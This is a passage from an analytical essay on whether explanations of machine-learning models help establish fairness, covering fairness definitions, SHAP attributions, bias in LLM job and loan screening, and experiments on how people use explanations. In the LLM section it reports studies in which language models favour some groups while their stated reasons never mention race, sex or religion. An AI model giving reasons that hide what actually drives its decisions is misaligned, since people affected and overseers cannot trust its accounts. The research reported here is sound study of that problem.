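The score and the decision can also meet different fairness requirements, as *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proposes. The lender with equalised odds could give its approved applicants scores of 0.857 in group A and 0.727 in group B, and its refused applicants 0.273 and 0.143. These scores are calibrated, because they match the repayment rates, and a single cut-off of 0.6 produces equal error rates. The lender must still give up predictive parity, since approved applicants in group B remain riskier. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common measures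 and found that at most three can hold at once.

Others choose a definition to suit the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because a missed case may matter most. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive imprisons someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads.

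Choosing a fairness definition to suit the context works best when one kind of mistake is clearly the worst. In lending, this is less clear. A good payer who is refused may lose the chance to buy a home, while a bad payer who is approved may end up with unmanageable debt, and the lender loses money. Knowing the context does not settle whose loss should count most. Experts also cannot assume that the public shares their preferences. Datta and colleagues cite research in which people who understood demographic parity better tended to like it less.

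### Statistical and structural fairness

The impossibility results take base rates as given, while structural critics ask what produced them. The COMPAS figures count arrests rather than crimes, and Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year she cites. If police catch offenders from one group more often, both the base rates and the error rates are misleading. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city where segregated housing and heavier policing raise the number of arrests in some districts. Equal opportunity measured against those arrests would not correct the problem.

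Loan repayments are easier to observe, but injustice can affect them too. Equalised odds compares good payers in one group with good payers in the other, so it does not account for why group B has fewer of them. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) proposes making the comparison in an imagined world without the unjust differences. If the whole gap between 60% and 40% were unjust, the base rates in that world would be equal and the impossibility results would no longer apply. But borrowers have to repay in the actual world, where a woman whose low pay results from discrimination may still default, and the loan could leave her worse off. Datta and colleagues warn that corrections can do long-term harm to the groups they are supposed to help.

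Ferrara criticises the usual definitions more broadly for treating people as isolated data points. For example, a navigation app that sends everyone along the fastest routes could ruin shops in the districts it avoids, even though it makes no unfair prediction about any shopkeeper. Similarly, if loan refusals leave group B with fewer businesses and lower incomes, its next generation of applicants will look riskier, and the lender's new training data will record this as a fact about them. A different cut-off might slow this process, but ending it could require better wages, different loan terms or public investment. Statistical definitions are still useful for detecting such a pattern, but meeting them does not guarantee a just result.

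Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", which also limits what explanations can do. SHAP might correctly show that low income led to a refusal, but it cannot show whether income that discrimination has reduced should count against an applicant. Someone has to decide that, choose between equal error rates and equal repayment rates, and justify the choices to the people who lose by them. The three lenders in the first table could give every applicant a true explanation and still approve different numbers of people from group B (250, 220 and 200).

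## What an explanation can show about whether a model is fair

A lender that has chosen a definition of fairness still has to find out whether its model meets it. According to premise 3, a true account of the model will show this. US regulations are based on a similar assumption. As Datta and colleagues note, they require lenders to explain refusals partly to prevent discrimination. But Datta and colleagues also cite research that found that explanations do not reliably show whether a system is fair.

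### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined what researchers say explanations can do for fairness. They searched two research databases in September 2022 for work published since 2016 and found 1,003 records. After reading the abstracts and full texts, they kept 122 articles that made an explicit claim about how explanation and fairness relate. They then followed citations to and from those articles, which brought the total to 175. They labelled each claim by its content and the evidence behind it, then merged similar labels until seven types of claim remained.

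The broadest claim is that explainability brings about fairness, with no indication of what kind of fairness or for whom. One of their examples comes from the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. The other six differ in what they mean by fairness and in what they expect an explanation to do:

| | Finding out about unfairness | Changing something |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness as a formula defines it | Explanations help people report whether a model is fair. They help people trace the sources of unfairness. | Explanations help people reduce unfairness. |
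| Fairness as people judge it | Explanations help people judge whether a system is fair. | Explanations make a system seem fairer. They help people apply their own idea of fairness. |

The claims in the bottom row depend mostly on how people respond to explanations, the subject of premise 4. One of them is that explanations can make a system seem fairer, which is desirable only if the system is fair. Deck and colleagues would therefore prefer explanations that raise people's opinion of fair systems and lower their opinion of unfair ones.

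Deck and colleagues conclude that the claims are often vague, often lack a moral basis, and often exceed what the methods can do. The lack of a moral basis is clearest in articles that treat any use of a protected attribute as unfair. They object that this assumes differences between groups come from personal choices rather than injustice. For example, students who can afford coaching and repeat attempts may get higher test scores than equally able students who cannot. A university can allow for this only if it considers which group an applicant belongs to.

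Deck and colleagues do not count how many claims have each fault, so they base "often" on their reading of the articles. Their third criticism is easier to check because it concerns what methods such as SHAP can detect.

### Why a low attribution does not prove fairness

Suppose groups A and B are equal in size, and 80% of group A but 30% of group B live in postcode 1. A lender's model approves everyone in postcode 1 and nobody in postcode 2. The lender records each applicant's group, but the model doesn't use it. The lender therefore approves 80% of group A, 30% of group B and 55% of all applicants.

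A woman from group B who lives in postcode 2 asks why the lender refused her. Her score is 0, and the average is 0.55. SHAP divides the difference between her group and her postcode. When the program is given only her group, it can fill in her postcode with postcodes from all applicants, which breaks the correlation between group and postcode, or from group B alone, which keeps it.

| | Correlation broken | Correlation kept |
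|---|---|---|
| Expected score, knowing nothing about her | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected score, knowing only her group | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Expected score, knowing only her postcode | 0 | 0 |
| Her actual score | 0 | 0 |
| Share of her group | 0 | −0.125 |
| Share of her postcode | −0.55 | −0.425 |

When the program keeps the correlation, her group lowers the expected score by 0.25 if it comes first and doesn't change it if it comes second, an average change of −0.125. Her postcode lowers the expected score by 0.55 if it comes first and by 0.30 if it comes second, an average change of −0.425.

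Breaking the correlation shows how the score would change if someone altered one input and left the other alone, and altering her group would change nothing. Keeping it shows how much learning a fact about her changes the expected score, and a refusal is more likely given that she is in group B. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that specialists still disagree about which method to use. Some recommend breaking correlations for nearly every purpose, because keeping them confuses association with causation. Others prefer to keep them in risk management, because breaking them tests the model on combinations of facts that hardly ever occur.

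In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from the website LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods, and then changed the top-ranked inputs one by one to the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the ranking from the method that breaks correlations, which makes this method the better guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change. But in a model that predicted deaths from health data, only the method that keeps correlations gave any weight to body mass index, which the model did not use directly. An auditor could detect hidden reliance on a protected attribute in the same way. Chen and colleagues add that the auditor could also simply measure which inputs are correlated with the attribute.

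An auditor who took the zero in the table as proof of fairness would miss a gap of 50 percentage points in approval rates. Deck and colleagues found published work that makes this mistake by treating a low attribution as a guarantee of demographic parity. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, prove that the inference is valid when the model is a weighted sum and its inputs are independent. Inputs are rarely independent in lending data, and here the connection between group and postcode produces the whole gap.

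The figure of −0.125 is a useful warning, but it does not measure the unfairness. The same rule refuses a man from group A in postcode 2, and the method that keeps correlations gives his group a share of +0.125, although being in group A did not help him. The figure also depends on what else the file records. If the file included first language, and everyone in group A spoke one language and everyone in group B another, the woman's group and her language would each get −0.083. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) warns that this effect can make a protected attribute look less important than it is.

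Sometimes both methods miss a difference. Mougan and colleagues give a mathematical example, adapted here to lending. Suppose half of group A's scores are two points above the average and half are two points below, while half of group B's are one point above and half are one point below. Learning an applicant's group does not change her expected score, so both methods give her group a share of zero. But if the lender approves only scores at least 1.5 points above the average, it will approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

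A high attribution does not prove unfairness either. The lender in the postcode example could raise group B's approval rate to 80% by also approving five in every seven group B members in postcode 2, chosen at random. It would then satisfy demographic parity, but only by using group, and the method that breaks correlations would give the woman's group a share of about +0.21. That attribution would be correct whether or not the lender is fair, which people would dispute, since those who think a lender should never consider an applicant's group would object to the policy and those who want equal approval rates would not.

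### Equal outcomes from unequal reasoning

Approval rates also do not show how a model reached its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard illustrate this with two loan applicants who are alike except for their group. Suppose the average score is 0.50 and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.60. For the applicant from group A, the model adds 0.30 for income and subtracts 0.05 for debt, which gives 0.75. For the applicant from group B, who has the same income and debt, it adds 0.25 and subtracts 0.10, which gives 0.65. Both get their loans, but the model applied different standards to them, and if both had owed a little more, the lender might have rejected only the applicant from group B.

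Popoola and Sheppard call this procedural bias, and they state a condition that rules it out. Let E be the explanation a person receives, G her group, and R everything about her that is relevant to the decision, which excludes the protected attribute and its proxies. Then for every value r and every set of explanations S:

P(E ∈ S | R = r, G = A) = P(E ∈ S | R = r, G = B)

To be fair, explanations must follow the same pattern in both groups and be equally easy to act on, among people who are alike in every relevant respect. If refused applicants from group A typically need to earn £1,000 more to qualify and similar applicants from group B need to earn £5,000 more, the explanations are unfair even if they are all correct.

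To apply the condition, someone has to decide which facts are relevant, so people who agree on all the numbers could still disagree about whether the lender that goes by postcode is fair. If postcode is relevant, we compare people from the two groups who live in the same postcode. The method that breaks correlations gives them identical explanations, so the lender passes. If postcode is a proxy, we must leave it out of R, and the lender fails, because postcode counts in favour of 80% of group A and only 30% of group B.

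Mougan and colleagues avoid this decision by using a stricter standard, which they call equal treatment. It requires attributions to follow the same pattern in both groups, even if the groups differ in relevant ways. But a model that seems harmless can fail this standard. Suppose a lender adds points for income to points for savings, and group A tends to have high incomes and low savings while group B has the reverse. The two groups' total scores could have the same distribution, so that their approval rates are equal at any cut-off. Although the lender applies the same formula to everyone, it would still violate equal treatment, because income contributes more to group A's scores and savings contribute more to group B's.

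Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They claim that for any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model that receive the same explanations. Their proof sketch assumes that the method does not test the model on every case it will handle in use. Two models can then give the same outputs on every tested case and different outputs on others.

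The proof supports a narrower conclusion. The proposition does not cover post-hoc methods that use the inside of the network, which include several that highlight parts of images. It also shows only that such pairs of models exist, not how often an auditor would meet one. Within these limits the point is sound, and an explanation may expose a problem, but one that reveals no problem cannot rule one out. Developers can also make explanations conceal bias, so an explanation that reveals no problem is even weaker evidence of fairness when it comes from an organisation with something to hide.

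Popoola and Sheppard recommend interpretable models such as scorecards, which they think can satisfy most of their requirements by design. Anyone who can read such a model can work out how it would treat cases nobody has tested. But the lender that decides by postcode uses about the simplest rule possible, and reading that rule does not settle whether postcode is a legitimate consideration.

### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

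Explanations can also be more accurate for one group than for another. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets on income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each dataset, explained both models with four methods, and checked how often the explanation predicted the same output as the model.

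The largest gap came from LIME's explanations of the network that predicted bar exam results. For the worst-served racial group, they matched the network 21.4 percentage points less often than average. On the income data, LIME's accuracy differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but on the hospital and reoffending data, the worst-served group was less than one point below average. Simple models meant to imitate the whole black box had gaps of up to 13.5 points. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its shares always add up to the score. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short.

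The worst-served group was not always a minority. Making the underlying model fairer usually narrowed the gaps between groups but did not close them. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), which tested six methods on three datasets, found that such gaps were more likely when the model was complex.

These gaps matter for premise 3 because they can distort what an auditor sees. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that if an auditor studies a simple imitation of a model, the measured gap in approval rates will be wrong by exactly the difference between the imitation's average errors in the two groups. Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, while the imitation approves 52% and 48%. The imitation is 8 points too low for group A and 8 points too high for group B, so a 20-point gap looks like a 4-point gap. The imitation could still agree with the model on about 92% of applicants,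 which most people would consider a good match.

### Tracing a bias that an audit has found

Explanations are more useful once an auditor knows that something is wrong. Suppose an auditor counts approvals at the lender that decides by postcode and finds the gap between 80% and 30%. The count does not show where the gap comes from. SHAP attributes the refusals to postcode, which gives the lender something to change. A second count after the change will show whether the gap has closed.

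Mougan and colleagues developed a tool for this kind of search. It trains a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions alone. If the predictions are no better than chance, the tool has found no sign of unequal treatment. If they are better than chance, the auditor can examine which attributions revealed the group. At our lender, these would be the attributions for postcode.

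The tool also rests on a result that partly supports premise 3. If attributions have exactly the same distribution in both groups, then so do the scores, because each person's attributions add up to her score. True explanations can therefore show that a model satisfies demographic parity, if the Shapley values are exact. But the auditor needs to know everyone's group to run the test, and could then compare the scores directly. The explanations add a list of the inputs responsible for any difference.

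The lender still has to interpret that list before acting on it. If it deletes postcode, a retrained model may use another proxy, such as the branch where people applied. Deck and colleagues also warn that removing patterns specific to a group can make a system less fair. Abusive language, for example, varies with the group it targets, so a filter that ignores these differences may protect smaller groups least well.

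Premise 3 is therefore true only in a narrower form than the argument for explainable AI requires. A true explanation can help people find the source of unfairness they have defined and measured by other means. It can also give them reason to suspect unfairness when they have no outcome data, but it cannot by itself show that a model is fair.

### Language models that screen job candidates

Employers now use language models to sort job applications. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the reasons these models give for their decisions reveal bias. They gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet pairs of résumés that differed only in details such as a name suggesting the candidate's race or sex. They always instructed the models not to discriminate.

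In a simple version of the task, the models treated the two candidates almost equally. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In one setting, asking the models to reason before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the employer was more selective.

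The models' stated reasons did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found race or sex given as a reason. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and again found no mention of either as a reason. An employer that relied on the stated reasons would have concluded that the models were fair.

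Looking inside the models was more productive. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and used the difference to find a direction that tracks race or sex. They then edited every list v as the model ran:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length one, v · u is how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If texts about men average 3 and texts about women average 1, the edit sets every text's value along the direction to 2 and leaves the rest of v unchanged.

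The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It worked even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction in a separate set of invented texts. This is stronger evidence than an attribution because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the bias shrank. The edit also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make the edit, which rules out rejected candidates and most employers that buy access to a commercial model.

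Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for unstated biases and extended it to loans and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. A language model proposes attributes that might affect the decision and, for each one, writes two versions of each application, with and without it. An attribute counts as an unstated bias if it shifts the tested model's decisions more than chance would explain and the model cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

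In hiring, the biases were 3 to 5 points, in the same directions as before. In lending, two of the seven models favoured applications in a formal tone, and three favoured applicants with better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than others with the same finances. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Either reason would look sensible to someone who saw only one of the two decisions.

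Stating a bias does not remove it. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes to say they were irrelevant, so Arcuschin and colleagues recorded fewer unstated biases for it. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, so their test cannot show whether it is acceptable for a lender to prefer a formal tone.

Even the direction of the bias depends on what researchers measure. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models and found that those released since 2024 showed either no racial gap or one of up to 3 points in favour of Black candidates. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for matched résumés, and every model gave the male versions higher figures on average, by 1% to 3%. The résumés also described men and women in stereotypically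 different words, which accounted for part of the gap. An employer could therefore find that a model favours women for interviews and still offer them less money on its advice.

Internal editing may not transfer to other tasks either. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), researchers removed the direction for gender from models that recommend books and films, and the recommendations for men and women became more different. They removed the direction in five layers, while Karvonen and Marks shifted it to a midpoint in every layer, which might explain the different result. In both cases, the researchers learned the edit's effect only by measuring the outputs again.

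## Whether people shown explanations make fairer decisions

An accurate explanation of a model changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Premise 4 is that people who see an accurate explanation make fairer decisions. Suppose our lender's model is biased against women, and a loan officer sees an explanation beside each recommendation. The explanation might make her feel that the system is fair, help her notice that it is unfair, or lead her to approve more of the women who would repay.

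These effects don't always occur together. An officer may notice the bias and keep refusing the women, or feel comfortable with a system that treats them badly. Yet Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) point out in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* that earlier research mostly measured how fair people thought a system was.

An officer advised by a model can make a mistake by accepting a bad recommendation, which researchers call over-reliance, or by overriding a good one. A useful explanation has to help her tell good recommendations from bad. If it only makes her agree more often, her accuracy will rise when the model is better than she is and fall when it is worse, and she will pass on whatever bias the model has.

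### Loan decisions with a model biased against women

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested premise 4 on loan applications. They recruited paid participants in the United States through the website Prolific, asked them to predict whether applicants would repay on time, and kept the answers of 350.

The applications came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers gave each applicant an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. (Our lender's two groups have the same base rates.) A model trained on these records favoured men. For some participants, the application stated the applicant's gender and the model used it directly. For others, the model used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some applicants had attended women's colleges.

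Each participant judged ten applicants. The model always predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was 67% of its rate for men. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers then told everyone that the model was biased, because it failed a US rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. They also told some of the participants who had seen the applicants' universities which ones were women's colleges. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

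The table shows how each step changed the ratio of the participants' approval rate for women to their approval rate for men. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the women's colleges, without explanations | – | +0.06 |
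| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the women's colleges, with explanations | – | +0.16* |
| Explanations and the fullest disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

When the model used gender, explanations helped people notice this direct bias. Their rating of the model's fairness fell by 0.89 on a five-point scale, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it rose by 33 percentage points. But people also approved 13 points fewer women. When the model used university, explanations had no significant effect on the fairness ratings, and people approved 7 points fewer women. In both cases, explanations increased agreement with the model's biased predictions.

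The participants' comments suggest why. Without explanations, some people judged the universities for themselves, and one dismissed a mixed college that the model counted in the applicant's favour. With explanations, people tended to repeat the model's assessment. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college", a reason for refusing her that came from the chart.

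Disclosing the bias made decisions significantly fairer only when the model used university as an input and people also had explanations. Even then, the disclosure mostly undid the harm that the explanations had done, and people with explanations and full disclosure decided no more fairly than people with neither.

The main weakness of the study is its measure of fairness. The researchers created the gap between 60% and 40% themselves and used it to estimate who would repay, so agreeing with the model tended to count as accurate. Explanations raised this estimated accuracy by 4 points when the model used gender and 2 points when it used university. The participants became less fair by demographic parity, but approval rates alone are not enough to judge whether they became less fair by equalised odds. The researchers also told every participant about the bias, after a survey that asked about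 fairness, so there was no comparison group to show how much practice or the survey alone would have changed the later decisions.

### The same recommendations with different explanations

Schoeffer and colleagues recruited 600 people through Prolific, showed them 14 short biographies and asked whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, eight right and six wrong, but the explanations varied. All six mistakes followed stereotypes, as the AI labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

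A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights on words connected with the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words connected with gender, such as "husband" or "dance". The researchers used LIME to produce the highlights from two real models with different vocabularies. The two models' predictions matched for all 14 people.

People who saw the job words rated the system's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 2.54 among people who saw the gendered words. But the two systems gave the same advice, so they were equally fair by any definition that compares outcomes.

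Participants who thought the system was least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who thought it was most fair. According to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override recommendations than people who saw job words. But they were no better at choosing which recommendations to override. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences were not significant.

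Highlighting gendered words nevertheless reduced the gap in error rates between female and male professors. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of about 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced it to 9.7 points. The gap grew when job words were highlighted, because participants followed more of the stereotyped advice.

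The gap could shrink without any gain in accuracy. The system labelled six women as teachers, of whom three were professors. A participant who overrode all six recommendations would correct three mistakes and make three new ones, so her accuracy would stay the same, but her mistakes would now affect female teachers instead of female professors. Participants who saw gendered words also mistook somewhat more male professors for teachers, which narrowed the gap by making outcomes worse for men. The narrower gap counts as progress under equalised odds, even though participants had not learned to recognise wrong recommendations.

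Goyal and colleagues found that an explanation openly showing the influence of gender made decisions less equal, while Schoeffer and colleagues found that such an explanation made decisions more equal. The difference may come from how the explanations were displayed. The gendered highlights in Schoeffer's study gave people no respectable reason to accept the advice, whereas the loan chart in Goyal's study also listed factors such as loan size and the applicant's occupation. When asked about a woman who the model predicted would pay late, one participant in the loan study replied that the "negatives aside from gender" still pointed that way. Neither study tested whether the displays caused the difference.

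The experiment's gendered highlights were unusually clear, whereas a real model might highlight gendered words in one biography, job words in the next and a mixture in a third. The experiment also left out mistakes that went against stereotypes, so it does not show what happens when people reject advice because they wrongly suspect it of gender bias.

### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

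The participants in both studies were members of the public, who may have lacked the knowledge to use an explanation well. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They had no AI advice for some patients, advice from a standard model for others, and advice from a deliberately biased model for the rest. The Hospitalist, a medical publication, reports that 226 clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the advice and 231 did not.

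Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly about 73% of the time, according to CLP Magazine. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. The biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

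The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this happened even though the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density has no bearing on why a patient cannot breathe, so a clinician who understood the image had good reason to ignore the model's advice. In Jabbour's view, the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to convey.

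The clinicians were only reading about patients, and they might take more care when treating one. The study also measured how often they were right, but not whether one group of patients fared worse than another. It therefore tests whether clinicians can recognise when a model is systematically wrong, an ability they need to correct unfairness.

Experts may gain little from explanations even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review of research on clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the prediction came with highlights on the scan. The gain from adding highlights was not statistically significant. The review judged only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, to be at low risk of bias.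 In one of those eight, a survey of 97 clinicians, respondents rated highlighted images as easy to understand and trustworthy, but these ratings do not show that the images improve diagnoses.

### Why people accept explained advice

These results fit a wider pattern. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reviews several experiments in which people who saw feature attributions accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw the predictions alone. One proposed cause is that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against simply accepting the advice. Another is that people treat the presence of an explanation, whatever it contains, as a sign that the system is trustworthy.

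Another limit of attributions is that they describe how the model uses the facts but not how anyone should use them, which is what a person most needs to know in order to disagree. An officer who learns that a missed payment lowered the applicant's score by 0.4 can't judge whether that is too much or too little unless she already knows how much a missed payment should matter.

Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud while they predicted incomes and occupations with the help of AI. People overrode the AI when they already had a firm view of the answer, when the explanation relied on a fact they thought irrelevant, or when something suggested that the case was beyond the AI's ability. Attributions increased over-reliance. Example-based explanations, which showed two similar past cases with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, reduced it. With these examples, people did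 better than either they or the AI did alone. The equivalent at our lender would be to show the officer two earlier applicants with similar finances and whether each repaid.

The study was small and did not measure fairness. 73% of the participants had postgraduate degrees, and many of them had long experience with machine learning. A lender would also be limited to examples from people it had lent to.

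A biased model can also keep influencing people's decisions after they stop using it. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on bidding in rental housing markets, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

Most of this research also does not compare people's decisions with those they would have made without AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier work for this omission and for studying only over-reliance. Goyal and colleagues and Schoeffer and colleagues gave AI advice to everyone whose decisions they analysed, so their results show what explanations add to advice, but not whether the participants would have made fairer decisions without AI.

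### A display that states the bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, did include unaided decisions and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They recruited 48 Americans through Prolific, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women, without selecting for legal expertise. The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose criminal histories came from the Broward County data used in the COMPAS dispute. The researchers rearranged these data so that race and sex did not predict who would reoffend, and added photographs of faces to the records.

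Every participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a display of the system's supposed ethnic bias. A line on the display showed how large the bias was and which group it disadvantaged, and bars showed how much each input contributed. Both the recommendations and the displays were simulated. The recommendations were balanced across ethnic groups, and the figures in the displays were randomly generated.

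A working version would need real figures. Daish and colleagues propose calculating them with a variant of permutation importance that measures how shuffling an input's values affects fairness instead of accuracy. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending is 20 percentage points more accurate for one group than for another. If shuffling the number of past offences reduces that gap to 5 points, past offences contribute 15 points to the gap.

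The researchers measured each participant's own bias as the size of the gap between their accuracy for Black and white candidates, whichever group it favoured. They did the same for men and women. The first three rows of the table come from their study. The last row is the average gap that chance alone would produce in an unbiased participant who judges 60% of cases correctly, which is about the accuracy people achieved.

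| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and bias display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap between Black and white candidates (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap between men and women (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from luck (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The display appeared to cut ethnic bias by more than half compared with unaided judgement. Its advantage over balanced recommendations alone was smaller, and Daish and colleagues call it marginal. But the number of decisions also doubled at each step, and gaps that arise by chance are larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone who judges only four Black and four white candidates can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With n candidates in each group, the difference between the two accuracy rates has a standard deviation of √(2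 × 0.6 × 0.4 / n), and the average size of the gap is a little under 0.8 times that. Quadrupling n therefore halves the average gap even if nobody's behaviour changes.

The gaps in the study are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate expected from chance. The display mentioned only ethnic bias, yet the gap between men and women fell about as much, which also suggests that chance explains the results. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but the calculation above suggests that these could account for the whole improvement. Their other measures of fairness are also absolute gaps, so they have the same problem. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of decisions could show whether the improvement was real.

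The study is more informative about whether people can read such a display. Participants were right 65% of the time about how much bias it indicated and 60% of the time about which group the bias disadvantaged. They also found the system harder to use with the display, rating its ease of use at 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they decided alone.

### Why noticing a bias is not enough to correct it

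The clearest difference in these experiments is between explaining a prediction and stating that the model is biased. A chart of contributions gives people reasons to agree with the prediction, and they have to work out that one of those reasons is suspect. Goyal and colleagues' disclosure meant that people no longer had to work this out, and those who already had explanations then became less willing to follow the model when it used university. The clinicians had to infer the bias from an image, which did not help them.

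Whether a bias is direct mainly affects whether people notice it. They noticed it when a chart listed gender but missed it when the chart listed a university. The results for decisions conflict. Displays that exposed the use of gender reduced inequality in the biography task but increased it in the loan task. Many people also judge fairness by whether a protected attribute is visible. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people became more accepting of using such an attribute once they learned that it made a model more accurate or equalised error rates.

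Judging by the clinicians, expertise offers less protection than one might hope, though it may still help in other settings. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare staff in which less experienced workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior ones tended to investigate further. But that study was about scores, not explanations of them. It is not known whether professional loan officers would do better than Goyal and colleagues' participants.

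More fundamentally, this kind of bias is hard to correct because it is a pattern across many people, while an officer decides one case at a time. In the loan experiment, the model approved three of five men and two of five women. To equalise the rates, a participant had to approve one of the three women the model had refused. She knew from the disclosure that the model was too hard on women in general, but not which of these three would repay. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing applicants one by one may have made this choice harder. If she picked at random, she would improve demographic parity but might lend to someone who would default. To pick well, she would need better information about the applicants, such as a corrected payment record, which an explanation of the model does not supply.

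Premise 4 is therefore not true in general. Explanations sometimes help people notice unfairness and sometimes change which recommendations they reject, but in these experiments they did not make people better at rejecting unfair recommendations. This is also a problem for legal requirements for human oversight, which depend on a person being able to catch a system's mistakes.

Telling people directly about a model's bias is more promising, but someone has to measure the bias first. A lender that knows its model approves too few women can usually retrain or replace the model, which is more reliable than asking each loan officer to compensate. Goyal and colleagues note that changing the model is not always possible, for example when an organisation can only use it through the supplier's interface. A lender in that position could warn its staff, but it would still have to count their decisions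 for each group to find out whether the warning had worked.

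## Accountability: who must answer, to whom, and with what consequences

Loan officers who see explanations still let some bad refusals stand. The women wrongly refused then need somebody who can make the lender answer for its decisions. According to premise 5, a true account of the model helps because people can use it to assign and enforce responsibility. Testing that claim requires a closer look at the definition of accountability, which comes from the study of government.

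### The parts of the relationship

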